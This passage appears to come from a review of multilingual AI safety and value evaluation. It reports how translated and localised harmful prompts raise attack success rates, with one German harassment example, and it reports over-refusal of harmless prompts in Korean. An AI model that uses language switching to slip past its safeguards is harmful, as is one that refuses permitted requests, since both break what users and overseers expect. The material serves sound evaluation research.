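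General caution in Korean may also contribute. Models refused more requests in Korean, including harmless ones, which some refused up to twice as often as in English. Even when they didn't refuse, 12 of the 14 models gave significantly less harmful content in Korean. This could reflect better safeguards, or the models may have given less useful detail.

Other Korean benchmarks showed the opposite content effect. Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, in which prompts adapted to Korea had a higher ASR than direct translations, and KSAFE-MM, in which culturally specific prompts, many with images, had a higher ASR than generic ones. CAGE relies on machine-written prompts and covers broader kinds of harm. KSAFE-MM includes new requests about sensitive Korean topics, not just prompts with one institution swapped for another. The direction of the content effect therefore seems to depend on how the prompts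 were made, even for Korea. The *ROK-FORTRESS* results are even less informative about languages such as Hausa, in which models are generally much weaker than in Korean.

### Templates with interchangeable references

Preparing four versions by hand is expensive, so it makes sense to start with one pair of languages. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues released an automated alternative, MSafeTemp, which they also used in the tuning experiments described earlier. Its main test set starts from 200 HarmBench prompts.

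A language model turns each English prompt into a template by replacing the words that make it harmful with labelled blanks, such as "target group". It then translates the template and fills in the blanks. Translated prompts get references that would make sense in many countries, while localised prompts draw on a list for that language, which includes local groups, organisations, events and loaded terms. A different model checks whether the finished prompts are coherent, in the right language and still harmful.

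One HarmBench prompt asks for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. A generic German version is about football fans harassing a referee, while the localised version is about a far-right movement harassing naturalised citizens. Olmo 3 7B refused all five generic German versions but complied with the localised one. The localised request is arguably more serious as well as more specific to Germany, and the team acknowledges that a local reference can make a prompt more severe than its label suggests.

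As the example shows, a "translated" prompt in MSafeTemp doesn't keep the references of the English original, so it isn't a translation in the usual sense. The team also filled in the English templates with generic references. Comparing these prompts with the originals shows how much changing the references affects the results without any translation. The table gives ASR for six of the models.

| Model | Original English | English template | Translated | Localised |
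|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Olmo appeared perfectly safe on the original prompts. Its ASR barely changed with the English templates but rose to 13.7% after translation, so the increase seems to come from language. The increase varied widely by language, from 2.4% in French to 25.8% in Albanian.

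Llama appears to show the reverse pattern, with an ASR of 13.0% on the original English prompts and 5.3% on the translations. Replacing the original prompts with English templates removed 5.0 points of that 7.7-point gap, so comparing the originals directly with the translations would make Llama's language effect look almost three times as large as it is.

### Local references and different failures

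ASR was lower on localised prompts than on translated ones for five of the six models in the table, and higher for Apertus 8B. There are three problems with concluding from this that local content usually makes models safer.

First, MSafeTemp has no localised English prompts, the fourth version needed to complete its two-by-two design. Without them, nobody can calculate the interaction between language and local content or tell whether the same local references would have had a similar effect in English.

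Second, the two averages come from different mixes of templates. Local references fitted only 27% of the HarmBench templates. That leaves about 160 localised prompts per language, compared with nearly 2,900 translated ones, so results for single languages are noisy. Olmo's ASR was higher with localised prompts in Greek (30.7% against 24.4%) but lower in Bengali (15.5% against 25.1%), and the Greek difference could be due to chance.

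Third, the model that wrote the localised prompts could rephrase the text around the new reference. When Neuwinger and colleagues held the wording fixed, localised and generic references led to unsafe answers about equally often. The lower ASR in the table may therefore be due more to the rephrasing than to the local content.

Although the rates were equal, models often failed on different requests with each type of reference. Of the HarmBench behaviours (the kinds of harmful help requested) that produced unsafe answers with at least one type, only 40% to 45% did so with both. Of the failures that occurred with only one type, about 45% were with local references.

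The team concludes that localised prompts find failures that translation misses. They probably do, but another set of generic references might have found many new failures too. Olmo gave an unsafe answer to 13.7% of templates with the first generic filling of each, and at least one unsafe answer to 34.8% with up to five fillings. A fairer test of local content would check whether generic and local references share fewer failures than two sets of generic references do.

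### Human checks on MSafeTemp

Language models wrote and checked nearly everything in MSafeTemp, so the human validation matters a great deal. Neuwinger and colleagues collected 600 judgments across 11 languages from native or fluent speakers with professional experience in AI safety or content moderation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompts averaged 4.43 for natural wording and 4.46 for cultural fit. The raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so the dataset's over-refusal scores warrant more caution than its ASR.

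The averages are reassuring for the languages covered, but ten of the 11 are European and the other is Chinese. No one rated prompts in Hausa, Bengali or Amharic, where machine-written text is more likely to be poor. Each language had only one or two raters. Greek had the lowest scores, at 3.38 for wording and 3.23 for cultural fit, which is another reason to be careful with Olmo's high ASR on localised Greek prompts. The 80 judgments of English prompts, none of which were localised, also raise the average for wording slightly. Ratings for translated and localised prompts are not reported separately, so the results don't establish how well the localisation worked.

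### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues relied more on native speakers in their August 2026 study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety dataset, and had native speakers correct the results. Native speakers on the research team then rewrote these literal translations to suit local culture and ways of speaking, while keeping the harmful intent. "Localised" covers more here than in *ROK-FORTRESS*, because the rewriting changed phrasing and idioms as well as references.

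The main analysis looked inside the models for the English safety signal mentioned earlier. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The team averaged the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, $r_{\text{en}}$, is a direction that earlier research has linked to refusal. They calculated the same difference, $r_\ell$, for literal and localised prompts in each African language $\ell$, and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

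$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in another language shift the hidden state as far in the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. A value near 0 means they barely shift it in that direction, and a negative value means they shift it the opposite way. The table gives results at one middle layer, with literal prompts before the slash and localised ones after.

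| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | 5.8% / 4.9% |
| Mistral | 2.1% / 1.9% | −0.6% / −2.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% | 3.7% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% / 0.5% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.1% / −2.3% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Most of the signal is already lost when the prompts are translated literally. Localising them reduced it further in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than about 3 percentage points. On this measure, changing the language matters far more than changing the local content. The exception is Swahili in Llama, which retained about 27% of the signal for both kinds of prompt. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili.

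The link to behaviour is weaker. The team estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. These low probabilities don't establish compliance, because the measure misses refusals worded differently and the models often repeated themselves, switched languages or produced corrupted text. In at least one case, however, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili, so it had evidently understood it.

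Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they only observed the hidden states. A weak refusal signal and a lack of refusals may occur together without one causing the other. Testing for a cause would require intervening, for example by copying part of the hidden state from an English prompt into the model while it processes the Hausa version. If the model then refused, the missing signal would be a much more convincing explanation. The abstract is worded less cautiously, with the findings said to "demonstrate" that current multilingual safety alignment is superficial.

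Poor language ability could produce the same pattern. The models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the hidden states before anything related to safety happens. A useful control would have been a language that the models handle reasonably well and in which they have had safety training. The team says no such control exists among open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

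## Testing values and moral judgments across languages

The benchmarks described so far count harmful answers. Value tests record which position a model's answers support on questions people disagree about, such as whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce, or whom a driverless car should save in a crash.

A value test has no best score, unlike a refusal test, where the best attack success rate is 0% in every language. If a model agrees with a statement in 70% of its answers, the tester has to compare that figure with another to interpret it, usually from the model's answers in another language or a survey of people who speak the language being tested. Preference tuning can also change a model's values by accident, because annotators who reward clear, polite answers may also be rewarding the opinions in them.

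The taboo scenarios in *XL-SafetyBench* test whether a model knows a custom, which is separate from whether its answers agree with it. A model may know that most people in a country disapprove of something and still give approving answers.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct method is to give the model an opinion survey. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and an international survey by the Pew Research Center. For each question, the dataset gives the share of respondents in each surveyed country who chose each option.

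The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a psychological theory that moral judgment rests on a few basic concerns. Its second version, MFQ-2, covers care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) tested language models on MFQ-2 in eight languages.

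Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, asked people for decisions instead. Each item in their dataset, UniMoral, describes a dilemma based on a psychology test or a Reddit post and offers two actions. Three people per language chose an action for each dilemma, then filled in the MFQ-2 and a questionnaire about cultural values.

Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) built CIVICS from statements they selected by hand, each working in a native or near-native language. The statements come from government documents, campaign groups, political parties and news agencies, and cover immigration, LGBTQI rights, social welfare, disability rights and surrogacy. The tester asks the model about each statement and records whether it agrees, disagrees or declines to answer.

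The fourth kind uses dilemmas with a fixed structure. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided which of two groups a car with failed brakes should spare. Its dataset, MultiTP, varies one feature at a time, such as the age or number of the people at risk.

| Test | Items | Languages | Text in languages other than English | Human answers |
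|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 survey questions | English, plus Russian, Chinese and Turkish in the original study | Translated by a language model, checked by native speakers | National surveys, by country |
| MFQ-2 | 36 statements | Eight in Aksoy's study | Official translations | Studies in 25 populations |
| UniMoral | Several hundred dilemmas | Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish | Machine translation from English, checked by hand | Collected separately in each language |
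| CIVICS | 699 statements | English, French, German, Italian, Turkish | Original text, with English translations for comparison | None |
| MultiTP | 460 dilemmas | 107 | Google Translate, partly checked | About 40 million online judgments, by country |

None of the five benchmarks combines text originally written in the language being tested with answers from people who speak it. UniMoral comes closest, but its dilemmas were first written in English.

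### The same stance, or one that fits the speakers

A tester can judge the results by whether the model takes the same stance in every language or whether its stance in each language fits the people who speak it.

The best argument for a model taking the same stance in every language is that a person's language is a poor guide to their opinions. Spanish speakers live in Spain, Mexico and the United States, and many people use two languages every day. If a model's moral verdicts depended on the language, a bilingual user could get two answers to the same question and never learn why. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) treats such a shift as a safety concern even if it resembles the way people reason in a foreign language. A model that matches local opinion can also repeat local prejudice. Jin and colleagues warn that the Moral Machine answers describe what people prefer,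 not what a system should do.

One reason to fit a model's values to the speakers of each language is that the people who supply the feedback may not represent them. For the model that Durmus and colleagues tested, the feedback came mostly from North Americans writing in English. If tuning carries their opinions into every language, a fairly small group shapes the advice that everyone else receives, and people's views may become more alike. Safety labels look less political but have the same problem. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets in which people from different countries rated the safety of text or images. In six of them, a rater's cultural background helped predict the ratings even after the team accounted for demographic factors such as age and gender. They estimate that without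 raters from the relevant cultures, developers would probably mislabel about 10% of the items as safe.

However, adding cultural background to their statistical model reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5% on average. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with similar cultural backgrounds, so it is hard to identify a single Hindi stance, for example. Researchers can partly avoid this by comparing the full distribution of answers rather than the majority view.

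The single-stance standard measures transfer more directly because it requires only the model's own answers, but it can't show whether the transfer was desirable.

### Measuring the distance between answers

Suppose $P_i$ is the share of the model's answers that choose option $i$, and $H_i$ is the share of people who do. Durmus and colleagues compare the two with the Jensen-Shannon distance. It first takes the average of the two distributions, $M_i = (P_i + H_i)/2$, and then measures how far each is from that average:

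$$d(P,H)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i H_i\log_2\frac{H_i}{M_i}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Durmus and colleagues report similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, averaged over all questions. The same formula can compare a model's answers in two languages.

In the following invented example, a developer tunes a model on English pairs, and the tester measures agreement with one statement before and after.

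| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English answers that agree | 60% | 90% |
| Hindi answers that agree | 50% | 60% |
| Hindi speakers who agree, in a survey | 40% | 40% |
| Distance between English and Hindi answers | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Distance between Hindi answers and Hindi speakers | 0.09 | 0.17 |

By the first standard, transfer is weak. Agreement rose by 10 points in Hindi and 30 in English, so the two languages are further apart than before. By the second standard, the limited transfer was harmful because it made the Hindi answers less like those of Hindi speakers. Stronger transfer would have improved the first result but worsened the second.

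Knowing what English speakers think would also help. If 65% of them agree with the statement, tuning moved the English answers from 5 points below that share to 25 points above it. The preference data would then be at fault, and Hindi users would have been harmed less because transfer was weak.

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "disagree strongly" are equally far from "agree strongly". It also penalises confident answers. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, compared with 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians. Models trained with RLHF tend to concentrate their probability on one option like this, so tuning could increase a model's distance from every population without changing its most probable option.

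Treating probabilities as opinions also creates a practical problem. A model that agrees in 40% of its answers exactly matches the Hindi speakers in the example, but each user sees only one randomly sampled answer.

### What tests of finished models have found

Asking a model questions in a population's language doesn't seem to be enough to make its answers match that population's opinions. When Durmus and colleagues asked questions in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia. Telling the model to answer as someone from Russia did shift its answers, but sometimes too far. On sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russian respondents chose that answer. The study tested one model, from 2023.

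*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test. The revised version covers 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in UniMoral's six languages. The models reasoned step by step in the language of the prompt before giving a verdict. The test uses four benchmarks. The judgments in ETHICS and MoralExceptQA come from English sources, those in CMoralEval come from Chinese annotators, and UniMoral has separate judgments for each language. The team machine-translated all but UniMoral. The score, weighted F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model's verdicts match the human ones.

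Models did best in English on the English benchmarks. On the Chinese benchmark, CMoralEval, Russian had the highest score (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. On UniMoral, the scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Only the result on the English benchmarks fits the idea that models learn a local morality along with each language. If they did, they should also have done best in Chinese on CMoralEval and about equally well in every language on UniMoral.

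UniMoral's human answers are native, but Kumar and Jurgens machine-translated its dilemmas from English. This weakens Farid and colleagues' argument that translation can't explain the gap on UniMoral because its data are native. The Hindi score of 0.32 also looks more like trouble with the task in Hindi than a moral disagreement with Hindi speakers. People chose the two actions about equally often overall, so random guessing would score about 0.5, and always picking the same option would score about 0.33.

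The models' reasons varied less across languages than their verdicts. The team used Llama 3.3 70B to classify the explanations given by one model, Qwen3.5 27B. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs consequences, was most prominent in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was. An expert checked only 40 of these explanations, all in English or Hindi, so the classifications in the other four languages are less certain.

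Aksoy's study is smaller and uses older models. Four models answered MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times in each. Aksoy grouped English, French, Spanish and Russian as Western, and Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese as non-Western. The table shows how much each model's average score changed from the Western group to the non-Western one, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
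|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.04 | −0.07 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −0.63 | +0.08 | −0.92 | −0.57 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.84 | −0.26 | −0.60 | −0.47 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.45 | −0.24 | −0.45 | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.19 |

Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language rather than imposing English norms, but variation between languages is evidence of adaptation only if the scores move towards those of the speakers. Mistral NeMo and Llama scored lower on all six concerns in the non-Western languages. This suggests that they used the rating scale differently, since speakers of Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese are unlikely to care less about all six.

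The study also compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages. GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty or authority when averaged over the languages, while Mistral NeMo differed on all six concerns. An average can hide errors that cancel out, and Aksoy reports larger deviations in Arabic and Japanese than in English. The significance tests treat 100 runs of one model much like 100 people, which makes even tiny differences look reliable.

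Jin and colleagues found less inequality between languages. Few of the 19 models they tested matched human preferences well overall, but the models did about as well in minor languages as in major ones. The English dilemmas use only 61 different words, so weak language skills may matter less than they do on UniMoral.

Differences in a model's moral judgments across languages may also have little to do with the lives of the people who speak those languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared models' moral ratings of stories across nine language communities. Some stories involved institutions that these communities should have experienced differently, and others served as controls. The ratings diverged no more on the institutional stories than on the controls.

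### How tuning changes values

In an early before-and-after study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared the opinions expressed by four public chat models with those of the Llama 2 and Mistral base models behind them. They chose 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that respondents in all seven countries studied, including the US, had answered, and calculated how much closer each model's answers were to US opinion than to opinion in the other six.

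The base version of Llama 2 was 0.3 points closer to US opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and the chat version was 4.5 points closer. For China, the same gap grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base version was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to US opinion, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to US opinion. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. These shifts are modest, and for Llama 2 they combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, because Meta did not release the version in between. Durmus and colleagues had varied the amount of RLHF in their own model and found no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled.

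Ryan and colleagues also found that preferences in a reward model don't necessarily carry over to the language model. The reward model behind Starling, one of the four chat models, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Starling's own answers hardly reflected this ranking. The researchers suspect that questions about countries were rare during tuning.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the two training stages separately. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved many versions during training. Each version answered 550 questions five times each, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The drift for a stance is its average probability at the end of a training stage minus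 the average at the start.

Supervised fine-tuning caused large drifts, often early in training. On immigration, the 3B Llama model became 38 points more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, it became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to instil opinions.

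Preference tuning on two popular datasets had less effect, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as "minimal to no value drift". That seems fair for DPO, which moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they tabulate. It's less fair for the other two methods, because supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, and by 27 points with SimPO, a method similar to DPO.

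The effect was probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ mainly in style. When the team built 9,453 pairs with opposing stances and marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. A study of value transfer therefore needs pairs whose answers disagree about values. With ordinary preference data, a tester might find no change in Hindi because there was little change in English to transfer.

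Very few before-and-after studies vary the language of the value questions. Ryan and colleagues tested other languages only for reading comprehension and question answering, and Bhatia and colleagues used prompts from an English dataset. Of these three studies, only *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) varies the language of the value questions.

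Weeber and colleagues used 239 political statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. The statements exist in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Before political tuning, models showed few significant differences between languages, although surveys find that opinion varies considerably between European countries. They point out that similar answers could mean that a model's answers in every language draw on one set of opinions, or that they draw on separate sets that happen to agree. To find out which, they used DPO to tune Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on English statements from party manifestos. They trained one version of each model to give left-wing answers and another to give right-wing ones, using 20,000 examples for each.

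Opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After tuning, the only significant difference reported between languages was in the right-wing version of Llama, on expanding the welfare state. The effect also carried over to a more open-ended task, in which the models wrote opinionated summaries.

By the first standard, this is strong transfer. The evidence that transfer was equal across languages is weaker, because the team compared languages on one policy issue at a time, with only 16 to 55 statements per issue, so a moderate gap could easily have failed to reach significance. The training examples and the main test also had almost the same format, which may have made transfer easier. By the second standard, the result is less welcome, because English tuning shifted answers in all five languages together, regardless of what their speakers think. Weeber and colleagues conclude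 that developers can't give a language its own stance by preparing data for that language alone.

All five languages are European and have plenty of training text. The team expects languages with less text to behave much like English too, but didn't test any. They also cite a less uniform result from 2024. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova fine-tuned models on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian text, tested cultural values in 12 languages, and found that the size of the change varied. They used ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. None of these studies tunes a model on English preferences and then measures its opinions in a low-resource language, as in the invented Hindi example.

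### What can pass for a value difference

A model may choose an option because of its position. If a model with poor Hindi always picks the first option, and "agree" comes first, it will seem to agree with everything. If each question is presented in both orders, as Jin and colleagues do, the model's measured agreement falls to 50%. This score can look like a balanced opinion, so the tester should also report how often the model gave the same answer in both orders. Jin and colleagues also list the two groups as plain options, because models reacted to the word "swerving" itself.

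Models' answers also depend on wording. Weeber and colleagues checked whether 15 models kept the same opinion when the prompt changed, and only six passed more than half of the tests on average. Pistilli and colleagues asked base models about each statement in six ways, three positive ("is it true?") and three negative ("is it false?"). The most common outcome was no majority for either side. A tester using only one wording would have recorded many of these answers as opinions.

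Forced choice excludes answers that a model would normally give. Aksoy forbade explanations, apologies and even words such as "cannot" and "however", and Jin and colleagues worded their prompts so that the model nearly always picked a group. Without these constraints, many models would decline or say that it depends. On the question about unmarried adults, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3%. Forced choice can also hide an effect of tuning. The largest drift that Bhatia and colleagues describe for WildChat was towards neutral answers, which a test with only "agree" and "disagree" would have missed.

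Free answers bring refusals back. Suppose that a model agrees 40 times, disagrees 20 times and refuses 40 times in English, but in Turkish agrees 60 times, disagrees 30 times and refuses 10 times. Agreement is 40% in English and 60% in Turkish if refusals count, but 67% in both if they don't. (These numbers are invented.)

Real refusals are also uneven across languages. Pistilli and colleagues counted 351 refusals by five chat models. At least 240 were responses to English translations of German, Turkish, Italian and French statements, compared with 52 for the German and Italian originals. This gap is weak evidence of greater caution in English about foreign politics, because one model, Qwen1.5 32B, produced 257 of the refusals, and the most common reason in its English refusals was a lack of real-time information, which is not a moral objection.

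Weak comprehension is the hardest problem to exclude, because it pushes answers towards chance or towards one particular option, as the Hindi result on UniMoral suggests. Testers can check for it by adding factual questions in the same format and moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees. If a model fails these in Hindi, its Hindi answers about contested issues are weak evidence of its values.

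A model that understands a moral question may still judge it differently depending on the language it reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* varied the language of a moral story and the language of the model's reasoning separately, in a two-by-two design like the one described earlier. The reasoning language affected the judgments about twice as much as the story language did. The order of the model's moral priorities stayed fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the strength of its judgments changed. Many models reason in English whatever the language of the prompt, so testers should record the reasoning language too. Otherwise, if tuning changes only the reasoning language, they could mistake the effect for a change in values.

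## Grading answers in every language

A gap between languages can come from the judge as well as from the model. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Swahili, and that the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in both. If the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English, it reports an ASR of 11.3%. If it catches only 75% in Swahili, it reports 9.3%. The model looks 2 points safer in Swahili, although it is equally safe in both languages. (These numbers are invented.)

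Let $\theta$ be the true ASR, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe answers it catches) and $f$ its false-flag rate (the share of safe answers it labels unsafe). The reported rate is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

For Swahili, 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.093. A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can work backwards from the reported rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Here, (0.093 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02) = 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language model judges.

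Missed unsafe answers matter most when a model gives many of them. After successful tuning, nearly every answer is safe, and false flags can make up most of the reported rate. For example, tuning might reduce the true ASR from 50% to zero in both English and Latvian. Suppose the judge catches 95% of unsafe answers in both languages but wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 5% in Latvian. The reported ASR then falls from 48% to 1% in English and from 50% to 5% in Latvian, relative reductions of 98% and 90%. Transfer to Latvian looks incomplete even though it was perfect, so comparing each language with its own earlier score doesn't remove this error.

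### Refusals, unsafe answers and gibberish

The judge needs a rule for answers that neither refuse nor help. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judges to count incoherent answers as safe, whereas Qin and colleagues counted invalid answers as successful attacks. The choice matters a great deal when a model writes a language badly. In one of Qin and colleagues' Swahili results, invalid answers made up most of the attack success rate. A separate label for non-engagement, like the one in *XL-SafetyBench*, lets readers apply either rule.

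Judges also disagree about what is unsafe, even in English. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several models gave fairly similar verdicts on answers about violence. But Claude Haiku labelled most answers that gave advice in regulated fields unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A tester can settle questions like this in the judge's written instructions.

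Zhou, Yao and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* for scoring refusals and unsafe content separately, because judges agree more about refusals. Their prompts contained English, Chinese and Spanish. In a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash, two judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, gave the same refusal label to 97.9% of answers. But Claude labelled 6.4% of the answers unsafe, and Qwen labelled 17.4% unsafe. Qwen flagged nearly everything Claude flagged and much more, so it probably had a lower threshold for what counts as useful help. The measured effect of language changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 points, which is some reassurance for studies that compare languages rather than report absolute rates.

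Two people later labelled 185 answers from the main experiment. Claude matched their final labels on refusal for 182 answers and on unsafe content for 178. In six of its seven errors on unsafe content, it marked a safe answer as unsafe. The two people almost always agreed about unsafe content, so an unclear category doesn't seem to have caused these errors.

A refusal rate can't replace ASR, though, because a model may decline less often without giving any more harmful help.

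### Native speakers

Native speakers are the best judges of insults, euphemisms and local references, and their labels are the standard for checking other judges. On the Aya prompts, for example, native speakers labelled nearly twice as many answers harmful as GPT-4 did.

Human graders are slow and expensive, and reading harmful text all day is unpleasant. They also disagree, so a tester needs at least two per language to measure how much. *XL-SafetyBench* had only one person per country label the answers used to check its judge.

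### Toxicity and safety classifiers

A toxicity classifier, such as Perspective API, scores how rude or hateful a text is. It's cheap and suits benchmarks in which a model continues toxic text. It works poorly for grading answers to harmful requests, because instructions for committing fraud can be polite. Perspective's language coverage is also limited and uneven.

Safety classifiers are models trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms. A tester can run an open classifier locally and get the same labels a year later, which matters when the tests before and after tuning are months apart. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, the classifier Qwen-Guard agreed with people on 92.6% of answers, almost as often as the much larger GPT-5 (93.4%).

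Safety classifiers' main weakness is language coverage. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard 3, including German, Hindi and Thai, but none of RefusEU's six low-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless used it as one of their two classifiers for grading answers. A classifier will still label an answer in an unsupported language such as Latvian, so the tester can't tell from the output that the language is unsupported.

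With only two possible labels, using GPT-4o-mini only when Llama Guard and the other classifier, PolyGuard-Qwen, disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of all three. It costs less because GPT-4o-mini reads only the disputed answers. In the team's earlier comparison, which used prompts rather than answers, the three models gave the same label more than 90% of the time, and Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini agreed most often. If the same holds for answers, GPT-4o-mini probably matched Llama Guard's label in most disputed cases, leaving PolyGuard with little influence on the final ASR.

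### Language models as judges

A general language model can follow detailed instructions, apply several labels and grade in any language it reads well, but it may refuse to grade harmful text. When Lee and colleagues tested possible judges for *ROK-FORTRESS*, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single model but returned verdicts for only 77.4% of the items. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost as accurate and graded everything. The refused items are unlikely to be random. If they are mostly the worst answers, leaving them out lowers the ASR, and if the judge refuses more often in one language, leaving them out creates a false gap between languages. Testers should therefore report the share of ungraded answers for each language and send those answers to another judge.

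Wording can also sway a model judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) studied artifacts, features such as an apologetic tone that don't change how safe an answer is. It found that judges that agree more with people aren't necessarily harder to sway, and that larger models aren't always better. The same judge could also give different verdicts when repeating a task. Artifacts are a particular worry in tuning studies because tuning on refusals teaches a model to apologise. If a tuned model apologises and then helps anyway, a judge that reacts to the apology will overstate the effect of tuning.

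### Panels of judges

In a panel, several models grade each answer and the majority decides. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel was more reliable, though artifacts still affected it. Running one model several times is a poor substitute for a panel. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), repeated votes by one model in one language did about as well as a single verdict. Combining the model's verdicts from several languages was unstable and did substantially worse on two of the benchmarks. The benchmarks tested reasoning and translation, not safety.

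A panel of judges may also bring only a small gain. Lee and colleagues compared all 2,024 possible panels of three from 24 judge configurations. The best panel overall was hardly more accurate than o4-mini alone.

### Translating the answers into English

Translating answers into English lets a tester use a judge that has proved reliable in English, and lets researchers who don't know the original language read the answers. The original grading of both MultiJail and XSafety used translation. But translation can remove an insult, or turn a garbled answer into fluent English that seems more useful than the original.

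*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares a judge's labels for models' answers in lower-resource languages with its labels for English translations of the same answers. The labels matched for 72.4% to 90.1% of answers, depending on the language. For Igbo and Swahili, the judge labeled significantly more answers harmful in translation than in the original. The judge may have missed harm in the originals, or the translations may have exaggerated it.

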